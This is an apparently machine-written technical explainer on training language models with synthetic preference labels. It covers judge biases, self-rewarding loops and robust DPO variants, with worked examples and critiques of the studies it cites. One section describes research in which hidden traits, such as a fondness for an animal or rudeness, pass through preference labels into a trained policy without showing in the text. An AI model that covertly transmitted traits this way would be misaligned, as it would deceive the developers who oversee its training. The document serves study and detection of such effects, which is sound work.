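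Implicit rewards can produce the same bias for a different reason. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if training on the seed slightly raised the per-token log-probability of a certain style, longer responses in that style get a higher reward.

In a loop, the policy then writes longer answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method on Llama3.1-8B, and the average answer grew by 42% over four rounds. The length-controlled win rate also rose, from 8.7% to 19.9%, so length doesn't explain the gain there. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, their own modified method had a raw win rate of 8.2%, compared with 3.4% for ordinary self-rewarding, but the length-controlled rate was 3.4% for both. The clearest sign of this failure is a raw win rate that rises more than the length-controlled one.

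The developer can also correct the synthetic labels before training. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of 58,000 synthetic comparisons, but people prefer it in only 60% of the audit sample. Dropping 7,250 of the pairs that the longer response won lowers the synthetic rate to 60%. Dropping the pairs with the largest difference in length first makes sense, because Mikhailov and colleagues' judges differed most from people on those.

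### Preference for the judge's own outputs

A judge that gives its own answers a high win rate may be biased, or its answers may be good. Chen and colleagues separate the two by subtracting a gold win rate, taken from three other models, from the judge's own verdict:

DBG = (win rate the judge gives its own responses) − (gold win rate of those responses).

A positive score indicates self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, if anything, underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Without the correction, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%.

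Chen and colleagues swapped the order of responses, averaged the two verdicts, and capped response length to keep position and length biases out of the score. Self-preference appeared much greater in small models than in large ones, with a DBG score of 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 41.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The 41.7% probably overstates the small model's favouritism. Its rival was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to which it should lose nearly every comparison, but a judge choosing at random would still give it a 50% win rate. A very weak judge will therefore have a high DBG score even if it has no preference for itself. Reasoning ability didn't remove the bias, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8%, against 2.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

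Because three models supplied the gold verdicts, this method would miss any preference that those models share with the judge. Mikhailov and colleagues used human verdicts instead and found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's responses by 11.0 points. But judges didn't always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. Self-preference was larger for naturalness and overall quality than for safety.

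Judges seem to prefer their own responses partly because the style is familiar. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in one "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Rewriting 116,000 responses would be expensive, so for most developers the practical remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the models that wrote the responses. In the running case, the policy writes both responses in every pair, so this bias favors neither. It becomes a problem when a pair compares the policy's response with another model's.

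Switching to a different judge won't remove mistakes that judges share. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than with people (a Cohen's κ of 0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. Each judge was wrong about 38% of the time, so if their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on only 0.8% of comparisons. In most of the unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, and some of these errors must be the annotator's, since only one person labelled each pair before review. Still, a majority vote of the five did no better than the best single judge.

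Reading the judge's explanations is also a poor check. Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators infer a judge's preference from its written reasons alone. When the verdict was wrong, the annotators still inferred that verdict in 87% of cases, so the explanations were usually coherent arguments for the wrong response.

### Traits that pass through the labels

Labels may also carry preferences that have nothing to do with the quality of the responses. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen 2.5 7B write five sequences of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, told in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, acted as the judge. For each sequence they computed

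Δs = log P(sequence | animal-loving judge) − log P(sequence | neutral judge),

and made the sequences with the highest and lowest Δs into a preference pair. They trained one policy on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Asked to choose a favourite animal, the first policy gave the target animal a higher probability than the second on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, where chance is 50%.

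An ordinary judge doesn't label data this way, with a neutral judge's score subtracted to remove nearly everything except the trait. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge state its choice in text, the results were weak and inconsistent, and with the system prompt as the only source of bias, the effect went in the wrong direction. With DPO, the effect was smaller in the second round for all three animals, so their claim that transmission strengthens over repeated rounds holds only for their supervised fine-tuning results.

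Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the subtraction and used a judge's full scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The students, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote numbers or made-up words. The judge was usually the student's own starting model with a preference for some animal added. Transfer was statistically reliable in 17 of 48 settings. With made-up words, the mechanism is partly visible, because judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, which didn't necessarily change the student's sampled answers. In another experiment, though, dispositions such as rudeness did appear in the students' answers.

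Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, which is a second reason to choose an unrelated judge. The developer can't find such a trait by inspecting the labelled text. They have to ask the trained policy a fixed set of questions unrelated to the pool and compare its answers with those of a policy trained on the same pairs with random labels.

### Confirmation bias

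Self-annotation strengthens the preferences a model already has. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *CREAM* that labelling by implicit reward and training on those labels both minimize the same DPO loss, and they use this to prove that the loop converges, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose the model wrongly favours one response by a margin of 0.1, which is a confidence of 52%. Training on its own label might widen the margin to 2, raising its confidence to 88% without any new evidence. A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that the model is improving. This failure shows up as confidence that rises from round to round while accuracy on held-out human labels stays flat or drops.

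*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, with theoretical guarantees for such loops. The reward in its analysis favours responses that are already plausible under the model. This helps if the plausible response is usually the better one, which a developer can check only with outside labels.

CREAM compares each round's ranking of the responses with the ranking the previous round's model would give. If the two often disagree, the responses are probably of similar quality and the label deserves little confidence. CREAM then smooths the labels as SPA does, but with α = 1 − C, where C is the consistency between the two rankings. Wang, He and colleagues report better alignment as a result. However, a model that has favoured long answers in every round will rank them consistently, so this check won't catch that bias. Keeping the seed in the training mix throughout,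 as Lee, Lim and colleagues do in SSPO, is a stronger protection.

### Shrinking differences and declining gains

As the policy improves, its worst responses improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected responses in each round of self-rewarding, and the gap between them shrank to a ninth of its original size. They argue that this weakens training because each DPO update follows the difference between two gradients, ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x). They prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. If those representations converge, the gradient goes to zero however the pair is labelled. The labels also become less accurate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair whose rewards differ by 2 is labelled correctly 88% of the time, but a pair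 with a ninth of that difference is labelled correctly only 56% of the time. Each error does little harm because the two responses are almost equally good, but the developer is spending resources on pairs from which the policy learns very little.

Wang, Wang and colleagues call the result a collapse, a stronger word than their scores suggest. The table shows scores for ordinary self-rewarding with Llama3.1-8B on the two familiar benchmarks and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

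| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7% | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 13.3% | 6.7 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 17.0% | 7.7 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 9.4 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 19.9% | 8.8 | 5.66 |

About three quarters of the total gain on AlpacaEval came in the first two rounds. Progress then slowed, and the small drops in the last round are within the noise. A simpler loop, which only fine-tuned the model on the responses it had rated highest, did decline. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 9.6% in the second round and ended at 6.6%, below where it started. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the dynamics of optimization alone can cause such a decline, even when the reward model is sound.

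Decline isn't inevitable either. In human evaluations by Yuan and colleagues, the self-rewarding model from each round beat the fine-tuned baseline by a wider margin than the model from the round before. They used a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas Wang, He and colleagues saw signs of fading gains mainly in models of about 7 billion parameters, which are weaker judges of their own work.

One remedy is to take the rejected response from the starting model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. This alone raised the final length-controlled win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. The full method also takes the winning response from a temporary, further-trained model, and reached 27.9% in two rounds. The risk is that pairs built from two versions of a model are easy to separate by style, so the policy may mostly learn to differ in style from its earlier version.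 Replacing self-grading with AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, also helped, but the 6-billion-parameter AutoJ did about as well as self-grading. The easiest remedy is to plan for two or three rounds and continue only if a human test set still shows an improvement.

### Gains that people do not see

GPT-4o judged all three benchmarks in that experiment, so the results can't show whether people would have noticed the improvement. Yuan and colleagues' human evaluation is encouraging on this point, but it covers only one model. We can guess the size of the risk from Mikhailov and colleagues' study, where the five best judges unanimously disagreed with the annotator on overall quality in 12.8% of comparisons. A policy that improved only in ways those judges favor would win on a benchmark that used any of the five.

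Choosing the policy with the highest score inflates that score, even when the judge is perfect. Suppose four rounds produce four equally good policies, and the developer tests each on 200 comparisons and keeps the one that scores highest. At a win rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of four independent scores is on average 1.03 standard errors, or 3.6 points, above the true win rate.

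In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. This is a different kind of training, but the selection step is the same. When the loop reused the same 16 test items throughout, the final score overstated accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, and stricter rules for accepting a change didn't reliably help. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items not used for selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

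A developer should therefore set aside some prompts before the first round and never use them for training, tuning or choosing a round. People then compare the current policy's answers to those prompts with the starting policy's, without knowing which policy produced which answer. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points, and each check costs $134, the same as the crowdworker audit.

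### What to log each round

Developers can log the human win rate on the reserved prompts only if nobody acts on it. A developer who uses it to decide when to stop training needs a second reserved set to measure the final result.

| Log | Investigate when |
|---|---|
| Share of pairs the longer response wins, by synthetic and by human label | The synthetic share is higher by more than the margin of error |
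| Average response length, with raw and length-controlled win rates | Length and the raw rate rise while the controlled rate is flat |
| Share of verdicts that change when the responses swap places (prompted judges only) | It exceeds the rate measured on the seed |
| Win rate of each model's responses, by the judge and by people | The judge gives a related model more than people do |
| Average confidence, and accuracy on held-out human labels | Confidence rises and accuracy doesn't |
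| Agreement with the previous round's rankings | It is low, which calls for softer labels |
| Score gap between chosen and rejected responses, from a judge outside the loop | It falls by half or more |
| Answers to fixed questions unrelated to the pool | They drift from those of a policy trained on random labels |
| Human win rate against the starting policy on reserved prompts | It stalls while the model-judged win rate climbs |

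## Robust objectives that reweight or correct labels

Even after an audit and a change of judge, some synthetic labels will be wrong, and the pool will still differ from the seed. A robust objective changes the training loss so that these problems do less damage. Some robust objectives give more weight than ordinary DPO does to pairs on which the policy's loss is high, while others give them less.

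### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training data. That is a sensible target if the policy will later face data from the same distribution. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the worst average loss over a whole set of distributions:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)], with U = {Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ}.

Here θ is the policy's parameters, z is a preference pair, ℓ is the loss on that pair, and P is the training distribution. The uncertainty set U contains every distribution Q within a radius ρ of P, as measured by D. We can imagine an adversary who knows the policy and picks the distribution in U on which the policy does worst.

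If D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the adversary's problem has an exact solution, which Zhu and colleagues derive in a few lines. Let h(z) = Q(z)/P(z) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each pair. The adversary maximizes E_P[h·ℓ] subject to E_P[h log h] ≤ ρ, which is the KL constraint, and E_P[h] = 1, which keeps Q a probability distribution. With multipliers λ and μ for the two constraints, setting the derivative with respect to h(z) to zero gives

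ℓ(z) − λ(1 + log h(z)) − μ = 0.

The solution is h(z) = exp(ℓ(z)/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], so a pair's weight rises exponentially with its loss. Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives the worst-case loss

λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ,

with λ chosen to make the sum as small as possible. In practice developers fix λ instead of ρ. The term λρ is then a constant, and training minimizes λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. A small λ corresponds to a large uncertainty set, and as λ grows the objective approaches the ordinary average.

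If λ = 1 and two pairs have losses of 0.3 and 2.0, the adversary gives the second pair exp(2.0 − 0.3), or about 5.5, times the weight of the first. The second pair's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 85%, and the weighted average loss rises from 1.15 to 1.74.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A loss of 2.0 means the policy gives the labelled winner only a 14% chance of being the better response. There are two common reasons. The pair may be valid but unusual, such as a programming question in a seed of mostly chat, and the policy hasn't yet learned to rank it. Or the policy may rank the pair correctly and the label may be wrong. A valid pair should get more weight, because the policy can learn from it, and a mislabelled pair should get less. The loss is 2.0 in both cases, so no rule based on the loss alone can treat both correctly.

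This matters most when the developer wants protection against a large shift. In the earlier example, programming questions made up 10% of the seed and 55% of the pool. The KL divergence between those two mixtures is

0.55 × log 5.5 + 0.45 × log 0.5 = 0.63,

so the radius ρ has to be at least 0.63 for the uncertainty set to include the pool's mixture. But the same set includes every distribution that spreads its weight evenly over about 53% of the training data, because −log 0.535 is also 0.63. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the mislabelled pairs have the highest losses, the adversary can pick a distribution in which 47% of the labels are wrong. Training would then aim to do well on data that is close to random.

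A smaller, better-shaped uncertainty set would help, and researchers have used unlabelled data to build one. In *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), Blanchet and Kang let the adversary put weight only on examples whose features appear in the labelled or unlabelled data, which rules out implausible inputs. In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019), Frogner and colleagues also constrained the adversary with unlabelled data, because overly broad sets produced classifiers that couldn't predict anything with confidence. Both papers are about ordinary classification. For preferences, the pool's text could help identify plausible prompts and responses, but the adversary could still concentrate on wrong labels.

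### Robust DPO: correcting for a known flip rate

If wrong labels are the main concern and they are random, a developer doesn't need an adversary. Robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance η of pointing the wrong way, and that the developer knows η. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. Writing ℓ(ξ) for the DPO loss −log σ(ξ), the corrected loss is

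[(1 − η) ℓ(ξ) − η ℓ(−ξ)] / (1 − 2η).

To see why this works, suppose the margin under the correct label is ξ. The training data has the correct label with probability 1 − η and the flipped label, with margin −ξ, with probability η. When we average the corrected loss over these two cases, the ℓ(−ξ) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(ξ) is [(1 − η)² − η²] / (1 − 2η) = 1, so the average is ℓ(ξ), the loss under the correct label.

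With η = 25% and a margin of 0.5, the corrected loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.22 if it is wrong. The average is 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.22 = 0.47, the same as the ordinary DPO loss with a clean label.

The formula has a simpler form. Since ℓ(−ξ) = ℓ(ξ) + ξ, the corrected loss equals

ℓ(ξ) − ηξ / (1 − 2η),

and the weight of a pair in the update is σ(−ξ) + η/(1 − 2η). Label smoothing, which SPA uses, subtracts a constant from DPO's weight, whereas Robust DPO adds one. It therefore pushes harder than DPO in the direction of every label, including the wrong ones. This helps on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the extra push in the right direction more than offsets the extra push in the wrong one.

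That argument holds only when there are many similar pairs whose labels can offset each other. For a single pair, the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A large network that memorizes individual pairs could therefore widen the margins on wrong labels without limit, so a developer should stop training early.

The assumed flip rate also has to be about right. Robust DPO in effect recovers the clean-label probability p from the noisy-label probability q by solving q = η + (1 − 2η)p, where η is the flip rate. Suppose p is 0.9 and the true flip rate is 25%, so q is 0.70. If the developer assumes 31%, which is within the 6-point margin of error of a 200-pair audit, the estimate of p is (0.70 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.62) = 1.03. No finite reward margin between the two responses gives a probability above 1, so training keeps widening the margin. If the developer assumes 19%, the estimate is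 0.82, which is too cautious but does no harm. A value near the bottom of the audit's range is therefore safer.

Correcting the bias doesn't restore the information lost to noise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that Robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many noisy pairs as DPO needs clean pairs, which matches the earlier Fisher-information result for labels near zero margin. The proof covers log-linear policies, where training changes only the network's last layer, and it requires the starting model's responses to be varied enough.

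Their main experiment trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of the labels in the 10,000 training pairs, and a sentiment classifier scored the model's reviews from 0 to 1. Robust DPO scored 0.99 throughout training, as did DPO on clean labels. With noisy labels, ordinary DPO ended at 0.88 and label smoothing at 0.83. When they instead trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The test favoured the method, because the noise was exactly the kind it assumes and sentiment is easy to learn. On HH-RLHF, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, Robust DPO improved on Llama-2-7B's starting win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

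### Dr. DPO: trusting the pairs that fit

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to protect DPO from wrong labels without having to estimate how many there were. Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

−β′ log E[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

where β′ sets how strongly the method reweights pairs. Each pair's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so pairs with a high loss get less weight. With losses of 0.3 and 2.0 and β′ = 1, the pair with the lower loss now counts 5.5 times as much as the other. This is exactly the reverse of the KL worst case.

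Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe Dr. DPO as optimizing against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". This description comes from a sign error. Their derivation has the adversary maximize the log-likelihood of the labels, which is minus the loss, so the adversary selects the distribution on which the policy does best. The same error affects their theorem, which is meant to give an upper bound on the loss on correctly labelled data. The proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, and therefore the loss from below, so it doesn't limit how badly the policy can do.

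The weighting makes sense for mislabeled pairs, even though its name is wrong. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the clean pair gets twice its usual weight and the flipped pair gets almost none. At the default of β′ = 1, the weights are much closer, at 1.42 and 0.58.

The table shows the weight that four methods give a pair in the update, scaled so that a pair with zero margin has weight 1.

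| Margin ξ | DPO | Robust DPO (η = 25%) | Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | KL worst case (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 0.18 | 20.09 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 1.23 | 0.79 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

With Dr. DPO, the policy learns most from pairs whose two responses it scores about equally, and very little from pairs it ranks strongly against the label. The KL worst case gives the latter over a hundred times as much weight as Dr. DPO does. Dr. DPO therefore limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also slows learning when the label is correct and the policy strongly favors the wrong response.

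Each pair's weight depends on how its loss compares with the losses of the other pairs in the batch. With a single pair per batch, the logarithm and exponential cancel and Dr. DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on HH-RLHF with different shares of the labels flipped. The table shows how often each policy's implicit rewards matched the test labels, and how often GPT-4 rated the policy's responses above the dataset's preferred responses.

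| Measure | Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Win rate | 0% | 54.4% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best in every row. It even improved accuracy when no labels were flipped, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the noise already in HH-RLHF. That is plausible, given how often the crowdworkers disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's was 5 points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, although its accuracy fell by 7 points. Extra noise shouldn't improve a policy, so some of the 12.7-point lead over DPO is probably due to chance.

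Wu and colleagues also studied pointwise noise, meaning poor responses rather than wrong labels. They link it to β, DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model learned from poor text, the policy has to move further from it to become good, so the best β is smaller. They give β = √(V/2ρ), where V is the variance of rewards under the reference model and ρ is the radius of the search around it. In the film-review task, when all the added data was low quality, a β of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. But lowering β did not make up for flipped labels, so it can't replace a method like Dr. DPO.

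### KLDPO and WDPO: preparing for different users

Xu and colleagues, who presented their work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, were concerned with policies whose later users have different preferences from the training population. Their methods are worst-case objectives in the usual sense. KLDPO uses a KL uncertainty set and gives pair i in a batch the weight

P(i) ∝ exp((ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/τ),

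where ℓ̄ is the average loss in the batch and τ is a temperature that does the job of λ. Subtracting the average doesn't change the weights once they have been scaled to add up to one. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe KLDPO as an extension of Dr. DPO, but the two methods weight high-loss pairs in opposite directions.

Like density-ratio weighting, KLDPO can only reweight the pairs it already has. If 30% of them reflect a preference for practical advice over sympathy, it can prepare the policy for a population in which 60% of people want practical advice, but it can't do so if none of the pairs reflect that preference.

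WDPO avoids this by measuring distance differently. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that one would have to move the probability to turn one into the other. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget can therefore alter the pairs themselves and is not limited to reweighting them. Searching over all such changes is impractical, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation that adds a gradient penalty to the DPO loss:

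L_WDPO = L_DPO + ρ₀ √(E‖∇_z ℓ(z; θ)‖²).

The derivative is with respect to the data z, not the policy's parameters. Moving a pair by a small amount δ changes its loss by about ∇_z ℓ · δ. If the adversary can move the pairs by a root-mean-square distance of up to ρ₀, it can raise the average loss by at most about ρ₀ times the root-mean-square gradient, which is the penalty. Training with this penalty favours policies whose loss changes little when the text changes slightly. Words are discrete, so in practice moving a pair has to mean changing the vectors that represent its words inside the model. The approximation is accurate when ρ₀ is small and there are many pairs.

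Xu and colleagues prove that both methods converge, but the rate they prove is slower than DPO's. Their bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, while DPO's shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times as many for DPO. Xu and colleagues don't know whether a better proof would close the gap. The guarantee is weak with only 2,000 trusted labels.

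They tested the methods in three experiments, all with labels from reward models. In a small test on GPT-2, the training labels mostly favoured text that expressed fear, and the evaluation gradually shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the training labels matched the evaluation but deteriorated as they diverged, while both robust methods remained fairly stable. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B on preferences that combined two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored the policies on five measures, at least three of which they hadn't used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

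In the third experiment, they had each model write ten responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They then tested the trained policies on standard benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MATH tests mathematical problem solving, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
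| Llama-3.2-1B | KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WDPO (ρ₀ = 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WDPO (ρ₀ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's lead on IFEval is large, but DPO seems to have damaged the 8-billion-parameter model, which did worse at mathematics after DPO than the 1-billion-parameter one. KLDPO may have scored higher mainly because it avoided that damage, which would still be useful but isn't the same as handling a shift in preferences. Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run WDPO on the largest model.

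The temperatures are also very low. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets 55 times as much weight, so in most batches one or two pairs would determine the update. This is tolerable when the labels are clean, and labels that separate the best of ten responses from the worst should be fairly clean. With SPA's labels, those pairs would often be mislabelled.

### DPO-PRO: doubting only the label

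Kim, Verma and colleagues argue that methods like KLDPO guard against more uncertainty than necessary. They reason that the developer can see the prompts and responses and collect more of them, so the uncertainty that matters is in the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary control only the labels.

It starts from a soft label, meaning a probability q that response 1 is better. The adversary can replace q with any probability p that satisfies

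(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

which is a limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. The loss is a straight line in p, so the worst case is always at one end of the permitted range. If the policy currently favours response 1, the adversary lowers the probability to q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or to 0 if that is negative. If the policy favours response 2, the adversary raises the probability by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1. This takes almost no extra computation and no approximation.

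Suppose q is 0.70 and ρ is 0.1. The permitted change is √(0.1 × 0.21), or about 0.14, so a policy that favours response 1 trains on a label of 0.56. The best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. If q is 0.57, as in the earlier SPA example, the adversary can lower it to 0.41, which favours response 2. But if the policy favours response 2, the adversary raises q instead, so the best margin is zero and the policy learns no preference from the pair. With ρ = 0.1, this happens for every pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65.

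Kim, Verma and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to adding a penalty to the DPO loss. For most pairs the penalty is

√(ρq(1 − q)) · |ξ|,

which is largest when the label is uncertain and the policy is confident. Robust DPO, by contrast, subtracts a multiple of the margin. It assumes that random noise has made the labels look less decisive than people really are, and it widens the margins to compensate. DPO-PRO makes no such assumption and narrows them as a precaution.

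When q is exactly 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. The developer therefore needs soft labels, for example from a judge's token probabilities, repeated verdicts or a reward model. Smoothing hard labels also works, but it treats every pair as equally uncertain. DPO-PRO also offers little protection when the judge is confidently wrong. With q = 0.98 and ρ = 0.1, the label falls only to 0.94.

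In their main experiment, Kim, Verma and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to supply the true preference probabilities and added label flips at a rate of 30% or 60%. They then used the same reward model to compare the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
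|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.008) | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

In Kim, Verma and colleagues' own figures, both DPO and Dr. DPO did better than DPO-PRO on the reward-model measures at 30% flips, although they write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods on these measures at every noise level. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, Dr. DPO won at both 0% and 30% flips.

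When 60% of the labels are flipped, every soft label lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and slightly favors the wrong response. DPO-PRO does better here because, at ρ = 0.1, it learns no preference from labels in this range, so its best policy is the one it started from. Its 24.1% is therefore probably close to the starting model's win rate, and DPO and Dr. DPO scored lower because they learned from mostly wrong labels. Learning nothing from such labels is the right result, but a developer whose audit showed a 60% flip rate would throw them away.

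The experiments used a batch size of 2, which may have disadvantaged Dr. DPO because it could compare each pair with only one other.

They also tried a task in which a language model writes reward functions used to decide which mothers a health programme in India should telephone. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO's win rate was 63.9%, compared with 45.0% for DPO. Without flips, it was only 35.3%, compared with 55.0% for DPO. As with Dr. DPO on HH-RLHF, it is hard to see why noise would raise a method's win rate, here by 29 points, and the dataset had only 190 prompts.

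### DoRA: discounting unfamiliar responses

None of these methods uses any information beyond the loss and the label to decide which pairs to trust. DoRA, from Zhu and colleagues, adds a classifier's estimate of how closely the responses resemble ones that people preferred. It minimizes

λ log E_P[exp(h̃(z) ℓ(z) / λ)],

where h̃(z) is the average over a prompt's responses of capped density-ratio weights from the classifier. High-loss pairs still get more weight, but only if their responses look like trusted ones. With λ = 1, a pair with a loss of 2.0 and an h̃ of 0.2 enters the exponential as 0.4. A pair with a loss of 0.3 and an h̃ of 1.5 enters as 0.45, so the adversary no longer concentrates on the pair with the higher loss.

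This partly addresses the conflict between hard pairs and wrong labels. It can stop an odd or incoherent response from dominating training, but it can't do much when both responses are good and the wrong one is marked as better, because h̃ averages over both and would barely change if the label were reversed.

Zhu and colleagues mostly tested DoRA on rankings of four responses. For each prompt, they added two responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to the dataset's two and ranked all four with a reward model. They applied DoRA to a listwise version of DPO, RRHF and LIRE, three losses that learn from rankings. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses on 400 prompts. DoRA raised the win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons across two models and two tasks. Most gains were between 1 and 5 points, which is within the margin of error for a single comparison. But if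 DoRA had no effect and the comparisons were independent, it would come out ahead in at least 11 of 12 only about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons share prompts and classifiers, so the true probability is higher, but the evidence that DoRA helps is still fairly good.

The most informative result is an ablation on Mistral-7B that tests the worst-case loss and the classifier weights separately. The table also includes the main experiment's win rates with neither component.

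| Loss | Task | Neither | Worst-case loss only | Classifier weights only | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | HH-RLHF | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| RRHF | HH-RLHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| LIRE | HH-RLHF | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| Listwise DPO | Summarization | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF | Summarization | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE | Summarization | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

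The worst-case loss alone lowered the win rate by 8 to 17 points in three of the six settings and raised it by no more than a point in the others, as would be expected if many of the high-loss examples were bad. Combining it with the classifier weights worked better than either alone in five of the six settings. The result for RRHF on summarization is puzzling because each part alone sharply lowered the win rate but the two together raised it, so training may have been unstable. It is also not entirely clear which formula Zhu and colleagues used, because their derivation and algorithm put h̃ inside the exponential, but the ablation has it outside the logarithm.

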